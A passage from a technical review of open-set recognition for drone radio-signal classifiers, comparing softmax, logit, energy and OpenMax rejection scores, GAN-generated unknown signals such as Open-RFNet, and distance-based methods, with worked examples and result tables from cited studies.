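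One remedy is to add a specially designed extra output class to the network. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that this class rules out this unlimited growth, because in a ReLU network it comes to dominate the original classes far from the data. The guarantee does not cover a new drone on a familiar protocol, whose signals are not far from the data.

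### How large the error is in measurements

Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on ordinary images from unfamiliar datasets. The last column below gives the share of these images that a softmax threshold accepts when set to accept 95% of the familiar ones.

| Training images | Mean confidence on familiar test images | Unfamiliar images | Mean confidence on them | Unfamiliar images accepted |
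|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.1% | Handwritten letters | 82.1% | 37.4% |
| House numbers | 98.0% | Photographs of ten object types | 73.2% | 34.8% |
| Photographs of ten object types | 94.9% | Photographs of other object types | 76.4% | 71.5% |
| Photographs of ten object types | 94.9% | House numbers | 80.0% | 78.3% |

Confidence is lower on unknown images, so a threshold can reject some of them, but the confidence ranges of known and unknown images overlap heavily. In the third row, a threshold that rejects 5% of the known images accepts more than two thirds of the unknown ones.

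The evidence for drone signals is less direct. Glüge and colleagues built a classifier with seven outputs, six for transmitter types and one for noise. They name unknown drones as an open issue and report no confidence values for them, but their field test seems to include an unknown controller by accident. They list the Turnigy controller in the training data as a 9X and the one in the field as an Evolution. The network labelled the field signals "Turnigy" 90% to 96% of the time, depending on the antenna's direction. If the listing is exact, the network gave a new controller model the label of an older one from the same brand. Glüge and colleagues count this as correct because their label covers the brand, but it would be a mistake in a library organised by model.

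Rejection rates are another indirect measure. Li, Li and colleagues tested a baseline that applies softmax to spectrogram features. It reached 88.71% identification accuracy but detected an unseen type only 42.90% of the time.

### Thresholds on softmax, logits and energy

The simplest repair leaves the trained network alone and rejects a signal when its largest softmax probability is below a threshold $t$:

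$$\max_k p_k < t \;\Rightarrow\; \text{unknown}$$

In the example, a threshold of 0.99 accepts the known signal (0.999) and rejects the unknown one (0.976). It also rejects many signals that it should accept. Suppose another type A signal resembles type B and produces the logits (9, 6, 1). Its top probability is 0.952, lower than the unknown signal's, so no softmax threshold can accept this signal and reject the unknown one.

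Rounding causes a further difficulty. When the top logit leads every rival by about 20, single-precision arithmetic rounds its probability to exactly 1. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) found that some methods gave so many unknown images the maximum score that no threshold could make the share of wrong acceptances low.

The maximum logit score skips softmax and uses the largest raw score:

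$$\max_k z_k < t \;\Rightarrow\; \text{unknown}$$

Now both type A signals score 9 and the unknown signal scores 5, so any threshold between 5 and 9 separates them. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) explains why this can work on real data. The logits are a linear function of the features in the network's last hidden layer, and earlier studies found that these features tend to be smaller for unknown inputs. Softmax removes much of this size information.

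The energy score keeps the size too, but combines all the logits:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

Familiar signals get strongly negative energies. The known signal has an energy of −9.0 and the unknown one −5.0, so the method rejects a signal when its energy lies above a threshold. The sum is the denominator of the softmax formula, which gives

$$\log\left(\max_k p_k\right) = \max_k z_k + E(x).$$

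For the unknown signal this is 5 − 5.025 = −0.025, and $e^{-0.025}$ gives the same 0.976 as before. Softmax works poorly as a novelty score because the identity adds the energy to the top logit, and since the two have opposite signs, most of the information about the logits' size cancels.

Energy and maximum logit rarely differ much. The negative of the energy lies between the maximum logit and the maximum logit plus $\log K$, which is 1.1 for three classes and 3.0 for twenty. The gap is largest when all classes score equally. A signal with logits (5, 5, 5) has an energy of −6.1, and one with logits (5, 1, 0) has an energy of −5.0, so the first ranks as more familiar by energy even though both have the same maximum logit.

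A weak recording of a known drone may also produce small logits, so a threshold on either score, if chosen using strong signals, could reject known drones at long range. The scores also don't limit open-space risk. If the unknown input from the example moved ten times further out along its line, and the constants in the linear function were negligible, its logits would be (50, 10, 0). It would then look more familiar under both scores than any real type A signal.

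For all three scores, engineers can choose the threshold from known signals alone, for example by accepting 95% of a held-out set. This sets the share of known signals that are rejected, but the share of unknown signals accepted as known remains unmeasured until unknown signals arrive.

### OpenMax

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) introduced OpenMax, which uses the whole pattern of logits rather than a threshold on a single score. In the paper's example, a real image of a hammerhead shark also raises the scores for other sharks and large fish, while the scores for birds and baseballs stay low. An image from outside the known classes may match the top score without matching the rest of the pattern. OpenMax measures that mismatch and moves part of the score to an added "unknown" class.

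After ordinary training ends, OpenMax computes a mean $\mu_j$ for each class $j$ by averaging the logit vectors of all training examples that the network classified correctly. It then computes the distance from each of those examples to its class mean and fits a Weibull distribution to the largest distances in each class.

The Weibull distribution comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest or smallest values in a sample. It suits this purpose because rejection depends on how far the outermost genuine members of a class lie from its centre. The typical members say little about that. The fitted curve gives the probability that a distance $d$ is too large for the class:

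$$w_j(d) = 1 - \exp\left[-\left(\frac{d - \tau_j}{\lambda_j}\right)^{\kappa_j}\right] \quad \text{for } d > \tau_j$$

Below $\tau_j$ the value is 0. The parameter $\lambda_j$ sets how quickly the curve rises and $\kappa_j$ sets its shape.

Suppose type A has mean (8, 2, 1), with $\tau = 1.8$, $\lambda = 1.2$ and $\kappa = 2$. The known signal (9, 2, 1) lies at distance 1 from the mean, so $w$ is 0 and nothing changes. The unknown signal (5, 1, 0) lies at distance $\sqrt{9 + 1 + 1} \approx 3.3$, so $w$ is about 0.80.

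OpenMax cuts the top logit by that proportion and gives what it removed to the unknown class. The logit for A falls from 5 to 1, and the unknown class receives 4. Softmax over the four scores then gives

$$p_{\text{unknown}} = \frac{e^4}{e^4 + e^1 + e^1 + e^0} = \frac{54.6}{61.0} \approx 0.89.$$

The signal that softmax assigned to type A with a probability of 0.976 now has a 0.89 probability of being unknown. Bendale and Boult also reject an input when its highest remaining probability falls below a threshold, because an unknown that closely resembles a known class may not lie far enough from that class's mean. Their example is another species of shark, and the drone equivalent would be a new model that uses a known protocol.

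The table applies each method to the four signals, with OpenMax adjusting only the top class.

| Signal | Logits | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | Energy | OpenMax probability of "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | (9, 2, 1) | 0.999 | 9 | −9.0 | below 0.001 |
| Known, resembles B | (9, 6, 1) | 0.952 | 9 | −9.0 | 0.94 |
| Unknown | (5, 1, 0) | 0.976 | 5 | −5.0 | 0.89 |
| Unknown, far out | (50, 10, 0) | 1.000 | 50 | −50.0 | 1.00 |

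OpenMax is the only method that rejects the far-out signal. It also wrongly rejects the known signal that resembles type B, because that pattern is unusual for type A. If the training data contained enough such signals, the fitted curve would start to rise further out and OpenMax would accept this one.

Bendale and Boult proved that OpenMax limits open-space risk, but only in the space of logit vectors. A signal that looks nothing like the training data can still produce a typical logit vector, and OpenMax would then accept it as a known class.

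### Tail size and the number of adjusted classes

The tail size is the number of largest distances used in the Weibull fit. With a small tail, the fit describes only the most extreme members of a class, so the curve starts to rise far from the mean and OpenMax rejects little. A large tail includes more ordinary members, so the curve starts to rise closer to the mean and OpenMax rejects more signals, both unknown and known. Gao and colleagues, who use a form of OpenMax on drone spectrograms, adjust only the tail size, choosing the value that best balances known accuracy against unknown rejection on validation data. This requires signals that stand in for unknowns, and the quality of the choice depends on how closely they resemble the drones that later appear.

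The second setting, $\alpha$, is the number of top-scoring classes that OpenMax adjusts. An unknown signal may score well in several related classes, and cutting only the first could simply promote the second. OpenMax therefore also cuts the runners-up, by a smaller proportion. Bendale and Boult multiply $w$ for the class in rank $i$ by

$$\frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha}.$$

The worked example counts ranks from 0, which gives the top class the full weight and cuts A's logit by 80%. If the top class has rank 1 instead, this formula can never remove its whole logit. With $\alpha = 3$, the top class can lose at most two thirds of its logit, and A would lose 53%. If the signal also lies far from B's mean, B would lose a third of its logit, and the unknown class would have a probability of about 0.60 instead of 0.89. With $\alpha = 2$, the top class can lose at most half, so the unknown class can tie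 with it but never beat it.

Adjusting many classes can also backfire when their logits are negative, because shrinking a negative logit by a proportion raises it towards zero and lowers the unknown class's score.

The printed algorithm also appears to contain a mistake. Its formula uses the exponential term where the text specifies the Weibull probability, which is 1 minus that term. As printed, the formula would reduce the logits most for signals close to the class mean. Gao and colleagues print the same expression, so anyone implementing OpenMax from either paper should follow the text.

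Published results give little guidance on choosing these settings. Bendale and Boult settled on a tail of 20 for classes with roughly 1,000 to 1,300 training images each. Bisgin and colleagues tried tails from 10 to 1,000 and adjusted between 2 and 10 classes, on three tests drawn from the ImageNet image collection. The best tails ranged from 250 to 1,000, and the best number of adjusted classes from 2 to 10, with no clear pattern. A tail of 1,000 includes most of a class's training images, so the fit then reflects ordinary examples more than extreme ones.

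They also had to multiply the training distances by 1.5 to 2.3 before fitting, or OpenMax would have rejected too many known inputs. This is probably because a network places its training examples closer to the mean than it does new examples of the same class.

### How the scores compare in tests

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 50,000 images from 1,000 known classes, 15,000 from classes absent in training and 15,000 "fooling" images, generated to get high scores while looking meaningless to people. OpenMax correctly handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images than the best softmax threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. Much of its strength lay in rejecting the fooling images. For example, one had a softmax probability of 1.0 for "baseball", which OpenMax reduced to 0. Drones do not normally transmit signals designed to fool a classifier, so the gain may be smaller for a counter-drone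 sensor.

The table gives Bisgin and colleagues' results for one ordinary network on two tests, both with dog breeds as the known classes. The unknown images show things unlike dogs, such as vehicles, devices and food, in the first test and other four-legged animals in the second. Bisgin and colleagues used no fooling images. The last two columns give accuracy on the known classes at thresholds that wrongly accept 1% and 10% of the unknown images.

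| Unknown images | Method | AUROC | Known accuracy, 1% accepted | Known accuracy, 10% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant | Maximum softmax | 0.881 | 32% | 55% |
| Distant | Maximum logit | 0.969 | 50% | 66% |
| Distant | OpenMax | 0.920 | 55% | 62% |
| Similar | Maximum softmax | 0.773 | 19% | 44% |
| Similar | Maximum logit | 0.852 | 28% | 50% |
| Similar | OpenMax | 0.759 | 17% | 42% |

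Accuracy was about 68% to 69% in every row with rejection off. OpenMax does better than the maximum logit on distant unknowns at the strict threshold but worse at the loose one. It does no better than plain softmax on similar unknowns. The maximum logit improves on softmax in both tests, and it needs no fitting and no tuning beyond its threshold.

On drone signals, Gao and colleagues compared plain OpenMax with their own version, which also trains on generated unknown signals. Plain OpenMax rejected about 93.8% of unknown signals, 2.24 percentage points less than their version on the same network, and accuracy on known signals was almost the same for both. Plain OpenMax did much better here than on images, but the recorded signals were strong, and the cleaning step had removed the quiet pieces.

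### Does better closed-set accuracy bring better rejection?

Vaze and colleagues asked whether open-set recognition needs anything more than a good closed-set classifier. They trained networks on six standard image benchmarks, using ordinary training and two versions of a leading open-set method, and found a correlation of 0.95 between closed-set accuracy and open-set AUROC. On ImageNet, with networks of very different designs, the correlation was 0.88 when the unknown classes resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they did not. Within one family of networks, it was at least 0.99.

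They then improved the ordinary classifier by training it longer, varying the training images more and softening the target labels. Averaged over the six benchmarks, these changes raised the AUROC of the maximum softmax score by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. Using the maximum logit instead of softmax added less than 2 more points. The classifier was then within 0.03 points of the leading specialised method trained with the same improvements. Much of the progress that earlier papers credited to new open-set methods may therefore have come from better training.

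Their explanation rests on calibration, meaning that a classifier's stated confidence matches how often it is right. With unlimited data, minimising cross-entropy produces a perfectly calibrated classifier. A network that makes fewer errors on new images is probably closer to that ideal, so its low confidence should be a better sign that something is wrong. But calibration concerns only inputs from the known classes. It guarantees nothing about a signal from a drone that nobody recorded, because no known name can be right for it.

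Bisgin and colleagues reject AUROC, the measure behind the correlation, because it ignores whether known inputs get the right names. In their results for distant unknowns, the maximum logit has the higher AUROC, but OpenMax names more known images correctly at the 1% threshold. The objection is not decisive, because Vaze and colleagues also test their newer benchmarks with OSCR, which accounts for correct naming, and the maximum logit is still close to the specialised method or ahead of it.

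A second result from Bisgin and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the claim, because it shows that rejection can improve a lot with almost no change in accuracy. They trained the same kind of network with additional images of animals outside the known classes, teaching it to spread its probabilities evenly over the known classes for those images. The AUROC of the maximum softmax score on distant unknowns rose from 0.881 to 0.966, while closed-set accuracy rose only from 67.8% to 68.4%.

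Gao and colleagues compared four networks on drone signals. All four had closed-set accuracies between 99.3% and 99.6%, but they rejected between 87.6% and 96.1% of unknown signals, and the most accurate rejected only 91.3%. When closed-set accuracy is this high, the remaining differences in it are a poor guide to rejection. Closed-set accuracy is a more useful guide for a poor classifier, such as one that must work with weak signals, and better ordinary training may be the easiest way to improve such a classifier.

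Vaze and colleagues also found that the choice of unknown classes affects AUROC more than their number. On ImageNet, AUROC was 5 to 6 points lower for unknown classes that resembled the known ones than for dissimilar ones. Raising the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.6 points. In a test on aircraft photographs, with a network trained on 50 variants, the maximum logit gave an AUROC of 0.907 on the least similar unknown variants and 0.823 on the more similar ones.

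## Training with synthetic unknown signals

The rejection scores in the previous section come from networks trained only on known drones. Another approach adds examples of unknown signals to the training data. A classifier for $K$ drone types gets one more output, which it learns to choose for signals that belong to none of those types. Since nobody has recordings of drones that don't exist yet, researchers generate these signals artificially.

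### How a generator makes an unknown signal

The usual tool is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator $G$ turns a vector of random numbers $z$ into an image, in this case a spectrogram. The discriminator $D$ receives real and generated spectrograms and estimates the probability that each one is real. In a conditional GAN, both networks also receive a class label $c$, so an engineer can request a spectrogram of a particular drone. Training solves

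$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}[\log D(x,c)] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(G(z,c),c))].$$

The discriminator raises this value by distinguishing real spectrograms $x$ from generated ones. The generator lowers it by producing spectrograms that the discriminator classifies as real.

A well-trained generator produces signals that look like those of the known drones, so they are useless as examples of unknown signals. An extra step must move the generator's output away from the known classes.

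In *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification*, Ge, Demyanov and colleagues (2017) use two such steps in their G-OpenMax method. They first mix labels. If the label for type A is (1, 0, 0) and the label for type B is (0, 1, 0), the generator can also receive a blend such as (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). They then run an ordinary classifier on the generated images and keep only those that it does not assign to the largest class in the blend. They train a new network on the known classes plus these images, labelled "unknown", and OpenMax adjusts its logits as before.

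Ge and colleagues trained the G-OpenMax generator on the handwritten digits 2 to 7, and it produced shapes resembling 8 and 9. On unfamiliar characters, G-OpenMax improved unknown rejection by nearly 10 percentage points over plain OpenMax. It did not clearly help on photographs, because the generated blends looked unrealistic or collapsed into a single class. Ge and colleagues assume that unknown classes share properties with known ones, so a system trained on Chinese characters will meet other characters and not colour photographs. Spectrograms of drone links are probably closer to the characters than to the photographs, because they consist mostly of dashes and blocks.

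### Open-RFNet

Gao and colleagues adapted this idea to drone signals in a system called Open-RFNet. Its input is a spectrogram of a 3 ms slice with the quiet pieces removed.

Two kinds of network extract features from the spectrogram. A ResNet-18, a common image network, extracts texture, such as the proportions of a video block, the sharpness of its edges and the distribution of power inside it. Its final step averages each feature over the whole image, which discards the pattern's location. A transformer encoder, which compares every element of a sequence with every other, captures the location by processing the spectrogram once as a sequence of time steps and once as a sequence of frequencies. Further layers combine the texture and position features into one embedding, the vector that represents the signal.

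The network then trains with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls embeddings of the same drone type together and pushes those of different types apart. Random changes to each signal in a training batch produce two versions of it. Each version in turn serves as the anchor $i$, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} = \sum_{i \in I} \frac{-1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p / T)}{\sum_{a \in A(i)} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a / T)}.$$

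$I$ is the set of anchors, $P(i)$ contains the other versions from the same drone type, and $z$ is a short vector computed from the embedding. The product $z_i \cdot z_p$ is large when the two vectors point the same way. The temperature $T$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Gao and colleagues describe $A(i)$ as the versions from other types only, but the standard form of the loss also includes versions from the same type.

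Suppose an anchor from a DJI Mini 2 has a similarity of 0.8 to another Mini 2 signal, and of 0.6 and −0.2 to signals from two other drones. With $T = 0.5$, the fraction in the standard formula is 4.95/8.94, or 0.55, and the loss is 0.59. If training lowers the 0.6 similarity to 0, the fraction rises to 0.75 and the loss falls to 0.29. In a batch of 128 signals from 20 equally common classes, each anchor has about 12 versions from its own class to move towards and 243 from other classes to move away from.

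Gao and colleagues chose this loss because cross-entropy depends only on the final prediction. If texture already predicts the drone type well, training with cross-entropy mostly improves the texture features and does little to improve the position features.

Next comes the generator. Open-RFNet uses a conditional GAN whose discriminator, here called a critic, gives each spectrogram an unrestricted score instead of a probability. The critic $C$ minimises

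$$\mathbb{E}[C(\tilde{x},\tilde{y})] - \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[(\lVert \nabla C(\hat{x},\hat{y}) \rVert - 1)^2\big],$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is a generated spectrogram, $x$ a real one, $\hat{x}$ a random blend of the two, and each $y$ the matching label. The last term keeps the critic's score from changing too steeply or too gently between real and generated images, which makes training more stable. According to its formulas, Open-RFNet does not blend labels as G-OpenMax does. It requests spectrograms of the known drones and keeps those that its own closed-set classifier assigns to the wrong drone.

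This filter is crude. Some of the images it keeps may resemble a new drone, but others may just be badly generated. A spectrogram requested as a Phantom 4 Pro could also perfectly match the Phantom 4 Pro RTK, another known class, and enter the training data labelled "unknown".

Finally, Gao and colleagues freeze the feature-extraction layers and retrain only the classification layer on real signals and the kept images. They then apply OpenMax to the new logits.

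### Why freeze the feature extractor?

G-OpenMax retrains the whole network. According to Gao and colleagues, this lets the network find features that separate generated images from all real ones. The generated images then form their own cluster, far from both the known drones and real unknown drones. The network has learned to recognise the generator's output, which does not help it identify a new drone as unknown.

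Freezing the extractor keeps the embeddings fixed. Generated images that the classifier misclassified tend to lie near the boundaries between known classes, as real unknown signals often do. In Gao and colleagues' plots of the embeddings, the kept generated images almost completely overlap with real unknown signals when the extractor is frozen and lie apart from them when it is not.

In the tests, the network rejected 93.84% of unknown signals with plain OpenMax and no generated images. Full retraining, as in G-OpenMax, lowered this slightly to 93.12%, while freezing the extractor raised it to 96.08%.

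The frozen layers learned only what distinguishes the known drones from each other, so they may give a new drone the same embedding as a known one. If they do, no new classification layer can separate the two.

### Results on DroneRFa

On the 20 known and five unknown classes described earlier, Open-RFNet correctly classified 95.12% of known signals, compared with 99.4% without rejection, and rejected 96.08% of unknown ones. The table compares it with its variants and two earlier methods that Gao and colleagues reimplemented: S3R, which rejects outliers among drone signals in a learned feature space, and UIOS, which was designed for retinal images.

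| Network | Rejection step | Known accuracy | Unknown rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RFNet | Generated unknowns, frozen extractor | 95.12% | 96.08% |
| Open-RFNet | OpenMax only | 95.23% | 93.84% |
| Open-RFNet | G-OpenMax | 95.29% | 93.12% |
| Plain ResNet | Generated unknowns, frozen extractor | 96.52% | 91.28% |
| ResNet with contrastive loss | Generated unknowns, frozen extractor | 95.75% | 90.48% |
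| Transformer without contrastive loss | Generated unknowns, frozen extractor | 95.79% | 87.60% |
| S3R | Its own | 90.86% | 99.20% |
| UIOS | Its own | 95.12% | 93.92% |

The published rates for each class are consistent with a test of 250 slices per unknown class, or 1,250 in total, so the gains of 2.24 points over plain OpenMax and 2.96 points over G-OpenMax amount to 28 and 37 slices. Gao and colleagues report results for only one choice of unknown classes and do not report any repeated training runs.

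Differences of this size may not be repeated in a second run. Kulhandjian and Aslanyan (2026), in *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler*, withheld the same two drone types in two experiments on simulated radar signals. A plain conditional GAN had an AUROC of 0.455 in one experiment and 0.630 in the other. A GAN constrained by the physics of rotors scored 0.557 and 0.489, so their ranking reversed. Unless other settings also changed, chance in training had a large effect on the results.

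The contrastive loss and the position features each lowered unknown rejection when used alone, but together they raised it by 4.8 points over the plain ResNet. This fits Gao and colleagues' explanation that cross-entropy neglects the position features. Of the 60 slices gained, 29 came from the Skydroid T10 and 20 from the Futaba T6IZ, while the VBar gained none and stayed at 90.0%. The T10 is closely related to the T12, a known class, so the better features may help most with close relatives of known classes.

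The combined features also lowered accuracy on known classes by 1.4 points, and some of the errors could cause false alarms. Calculating from the published rates, Open-RFNet failed to identify about 234 of some 4,800 known slices and rejected all but about three of these as unknown. The 234 include roughly 24 of the 242 background slices, while the plain ResNet failed to identify 6. An operator would see nearly all of those 24 as unknown signals although no drone was transmitting, unless the sensor waited for several such slices before raising an alert.

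S3R rejected nearly all unknown signals but correctly identified fewer than 80% of the signals from three known drones: the Matrice 100, Matrice 200 and Inspire 2. This may only reflect a stricter threshold for accepting signals as known than Open-RFNet uses. Gao and colleagues tuned Open-RFNet's tail size to balance known-signal accuracy against unknown-signal rejection, which partly explains why its two rates differ by less than one percentage point. They do not report AUROC or OSCR, which would compare the methods across thresholds.

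Gao and colleagues also applied the rejection steps of S3R and UIOS to Open-RFNet's features. S3R's step rejected 88.64% of unknown signals, and UIOS's rejected none. Each step needs a network trained with a matching loss, so this comparison mainly shows that the steps don't transfer to a network trained differently.

Open-RFNet has about 206 million parameters, while the plain ResNet it was compared with has 0.7 million. It takes 54 ms to classify a slice, and the ResNet takes 14 ms. Receiving the slice adds 3 ms and preprocessing about 22 ms, for a total of roughly 79 ms, which is fast enough for an operator. But a sensor that processed one slice at a time would analyse only about 13 slices a second, or 4% of the signal. Processing many slices in parallel would raise that share.

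### Signals unlike any known drone

Open-RFNet's generator trains only on known drones and produces every spectrogram from a known drone's label, so its faulty spectrograms are distorted versions of familiar signals. They may not resemble the signal of a drone with a very different protocol, such as one whose chirps appear as diagonal lines.

The DroneRFa test cannot show whether this matters, because none of its five unknown classes was chosen for being unlike everything in the training set. Two are closely related to classes in the training set. The other three are controllers, and the training set contains several other controllers, including the FrSky X20 and the RadioLink AT9S.

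If the retrained classification layer is linear, generated signals that lie between known classes teach it to reject signals in that gap, but it still assigns signals on the far side of a known class to that class. This is because the region of embeddings that a linear layer assigns to any one class is convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Suppose the "unknown" region contains a point halfway between the clusters for the Mini 2 and the Mavic 3, and also a point on the same line but beyond the Mini 2. The Mini 2 cluster lies between these points, so the layer would have to reject Mini 2 signals as well.

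OpenMax rejects signals far from every known class by measuring their distance from each class mean. In the test, it rejected most unknown signals without any generated examples. Generated signals are therefore probably most useful for new drones that resemble known ones, and failing to imitate a protocol unlike the known ones matters less. OpenMax would still accept such a protocol if the frozen layers placed it close to a known class.

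Other researchers have tried to control how far the generated examples lie from the known classes. Karunaratne, Hanna and Cabric (2021), in *Open Set RF Fingerprinting using Generative Outlier Augmentation*, did this for recognising individual Wi-Fi transmitters. They compressed signals from authorised transmitters into short vectors, fitted the smallest ellipsoid around them, and drew random points from a shell just outside it. A decoder turned these points back into signals. Accuracy peaked at an intermediate shell thickness, presumably because a thinner shell produces signals too similar to the authorised ones and a thicker shell produces signals unlike real transmissions.

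With five authorised transmitters, the generated signals raised accuracy by more than 15 points, but with 15 transmitters they gave no gain. A second method, which searches for each outlier by optimisation and needs no shell thickness, still helped with 15 transmitters but took 30 times as long. Karunaratne and colleagues found the best thickness for the first method by measuring accuracy on the test set, which contained real unauthorised transmitters, but a counter-drone engineer has no such set for future drones. All their transmitters were Wi-Fi devices of three types on the same channel, so the test gives little evidence about new protocols.

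Image researchers also disagree about how far synthetic outliers should be from the known classes. *VOS*, an earlier method, places them close to class boundaries, while *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) places them beyond the main clusters, in regions that no real image occupies.

### Generated unknowns in modulation recognition

Radio researchers have tested generated unknowns more widely on modulation types, the ways in which a signal encodes data. Li, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Expert Knowledge for Automatic Modulation Open Set Recognition*, train the generator alongside the classifier and steer it. For each class the classifier learns a centre $P$ and a point $P_n$ that stands for everything outside the class. The generator minimises

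$$-\log D(G(z)) + \gamma \max\{\ell(G(z),P_n) - \ell(G(z),P) + R,\; 0\},$$

where $\ell$ is a distance between embeddings, $R$ is a margin and $\gamma$ is a small weight. The first part keeps the output realistic. The second penalises signals that are not closer to $P_n$ than to the class centre by at least the margin.

The table shows how adding generated unknowns changed the AUROC of three methods, on a 100-point scale. Li, Wen and colleagues designed MMPRF, while ARPL and CGDL come from image recognition.

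| Dataset | MMPRF | ARPL | CGDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadioML 2016.10A | +3.0 | −10.5 | −3.1 |
| Sig-2019 | +2.3 | +2.0 | +7.0 |
| RadioML 2018.01A | +1.4 | +8.3 | −12.7 |
| HisarMod2019.1 | +2.1 | −15.3 | −3.8 |
| MIMOSigRef-SD | +1.0 | −8.7 | −1.0 |

Steered generation helped MMPRF on every dataset, about as much as it helped Open-RFNet on drones. Generated unknowns hurt the image methods more than they helped. MMPRF had an AUROC of at least 89 before training with generated signals, whereas ARPL and CGDL mostly scored between 50 and 65, so they had little structure for the generated signals to improve. Li, Wen and colleagues also had more reason to tune their own method than the others.

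A simpler alternative to a GAN is to blend the features of known signals and use the blends as stand-ins for unknown classes. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Abstain on Unseen Radio Signals*, tested one such method, MLFDL, on 11 modulation types. Its AUROC was 60.6 when the unknown types included 8PSK, which encodes data in eight carrier phases, and the known types included QPSK, which uses four. The AUROC rose to 89.2 when QPSK was also treated as unknown. Blending known classes did not prepare the classifier for an unknown type closely related to a known one, which is where such examples should help most.

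### Diffusion models

Diffusion models generate an image by removing noise from it in many small steps. *Waves of Imagination* (2025) uses one to produce realistic spectrograms of radar, LTE and 5G signals. Like a GAN, the model imitates its training data, so its spectrograms would need the same blending or filtering before they could serve as unknown signals. Closer imitation would reduce the number of malformed spectrograms, but it would not make the model more likely to generate a new protocol.

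Other radio work uses diffusion models to detect unknown signals rather than generate them. The survey *Generative Diffusion Models for Wireless Networks* (2025) describes a system by Wang and colleagues that identifies unknown transmitters partly by turning a received signal into noise and then restoring it. *CITADEL* (2026) combines a diffusion model with two other novelty scores to detect unfamiliar jamming attacks on industrial networks. It detected 96.9% of these attacks with all three and 57.8% without the diffusion model.

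The radar experiments by Kulhandjian and Aslanyan suggest that generated signals also need to obey physical rules. They used generated spectrograms as extra examples of known drones. Spectrograms from a plain conditional GAN lowered accuracy on known drones from 84.6% to 78.0%, because nothing forced the rotor speed in an image to match its label. Adding penalties for impossible blade motion raised accuracy to 91.1%, but adding noise and small shifts to the real spectrograms raised it to 91.0%. No version separated unknown drones from known ones much better than chance. A generator of drone radio links could use similar penalties, for example on burst lengths that contradict the protocol, but those rules would come from known protocols.

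### Real signals as examples of "unknown"

Real recordings avoid the generator's artefacts. In the image tests by Bisgin and colleagues, training with photographs of extra animals improved rejection considerably. A counter-drone team could similarly use recordings of Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and drones outside its library, but a few real examples may not represent other unknown signals.

In *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting*, Mondal and Sundaramoorthi (2026) measured this risk on recordings from four mobile-phone base stations. They trained a classifier on three stations and treated the fourth as unknown. The detectors they compared reshape the network's features before computing an energy score, and the most flexible one has seven adjustable parameters. They set these parameters with real signals that the fourth station sent on one day, then tested on its signals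 from a different day. For one of the two choices of tuning day, the seven-parameter detector had an AUROC of 0.450, worse than guessing, even though the unknown transmitter was the same on both days.

They then set the parameters without any signals from the fourth station. They trained six extra networks, each without two of the six known classes (a class was one station on one day), and tuned the detector to reject the missing classes. On first-day signals, this gave an AUROC of 0.932, up from 0.450 when they tuned the detector on the fourth station's second-day signals. In the other direction, from the first day to the second, the two methods performed almost equally, at 0.757 and 0.758. When the fourth station's signals came from both days, and so were more varied, tuning on them did slightly better than tuning on the missing classes, at 0.935 against 0.902.

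The same approach would suit a library of 20 drones. Engineers could leave a few types out of training at a time and tune the rejection step on their real signals, without a generator. This would require several extra training runs, and the withheld drones would still be types that had already been recorded.

Zhang and colleagues also use known signals as examples of "unknown", without withholding any class from training. They connect a small language model to the receiver's IQ samples and give it a list of possible modulation types plus the option "unknown". Each training signal appears with two lists, each containing half of the known types. The correct answer is the signal's type if it is on the list and "unknown" otherwise.

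The model could learn a shortcut in this training by matching every signal to the nearest known type and outputting "unknown" only when that type is off the list. In use, every known type would be listed, so the model would never reject anything. In tests, however, the training carried over to new types. The average OSCR over four choices of unknown types was 83.4 on a 100-point scale, against 76.7 for MLFDL, the best of 18 other methods. But with five unknown types, a threshold that accepted 95% of known signals also accepted 90% of unknown ones, compared with 54% for MLFDL.

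## Rejecting signals that lie far from every known class

Distance-based methods need no examples of unknown drones, real or generated. The network learns to place signals of the same type close together in its embedding space, engineers set a boundary around each type, and the sensor classifies a signal as unknown if it falls outside all of these boundaries. This relies on signals from new drones falling between or beyond the known types.

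### Making each type compact

Training with cross-entropy alone leaves little empty space. It only requires the correct logit to exceed the others, so the embeddings of one type can spread over a wide area as long as they stay on the right side of the boundary. Two extra loss terms deal with this. In a common form, for embeddings $z_i$ with class centres $\mu_k$, they are

$$L_{\text{cen}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \lVert z_i - \mu_{y_i}\rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{sep}} = \sum_{j<k} \max\big(0,\; m - \lVert \mu_j - \mu_k\rVert\big).$$

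The compactness term $L_{\text{cen}}$ pulls each signal towards the centre of its own class. The separation term $L_{\text{sep}}$ pushes two centres apart until the distance between them reaches the margin $m$. If type A has its centre at (10, 0) and type B at (0, 10), a type A signal at (8, 1) adds 4 + 1 = 5 to the compactness sum, and moving it to (9, 0.5) cuts this to 1.25. The centres are 14.1 apart, so with a margin of 20 the separation penalty is 5.9. Open-RFNet's contrastive loss has the same purpose but compares signals with each other instead of with a centre.

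Training for compact clusters can make the network discard features it needs to detect unknown drones. If every known drone has its own burst width, the network can satisfy both loss terms by encoding width and ignoring the spacing between bursts. A new drone with the Mini 3 Pro's burst width but a different hopping rhythm would land in the middle of the Mini 3 Pro cluster, and no distance limit could exclude it without excluding the Mini 3 Pro too.

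### Three ways to measure distance

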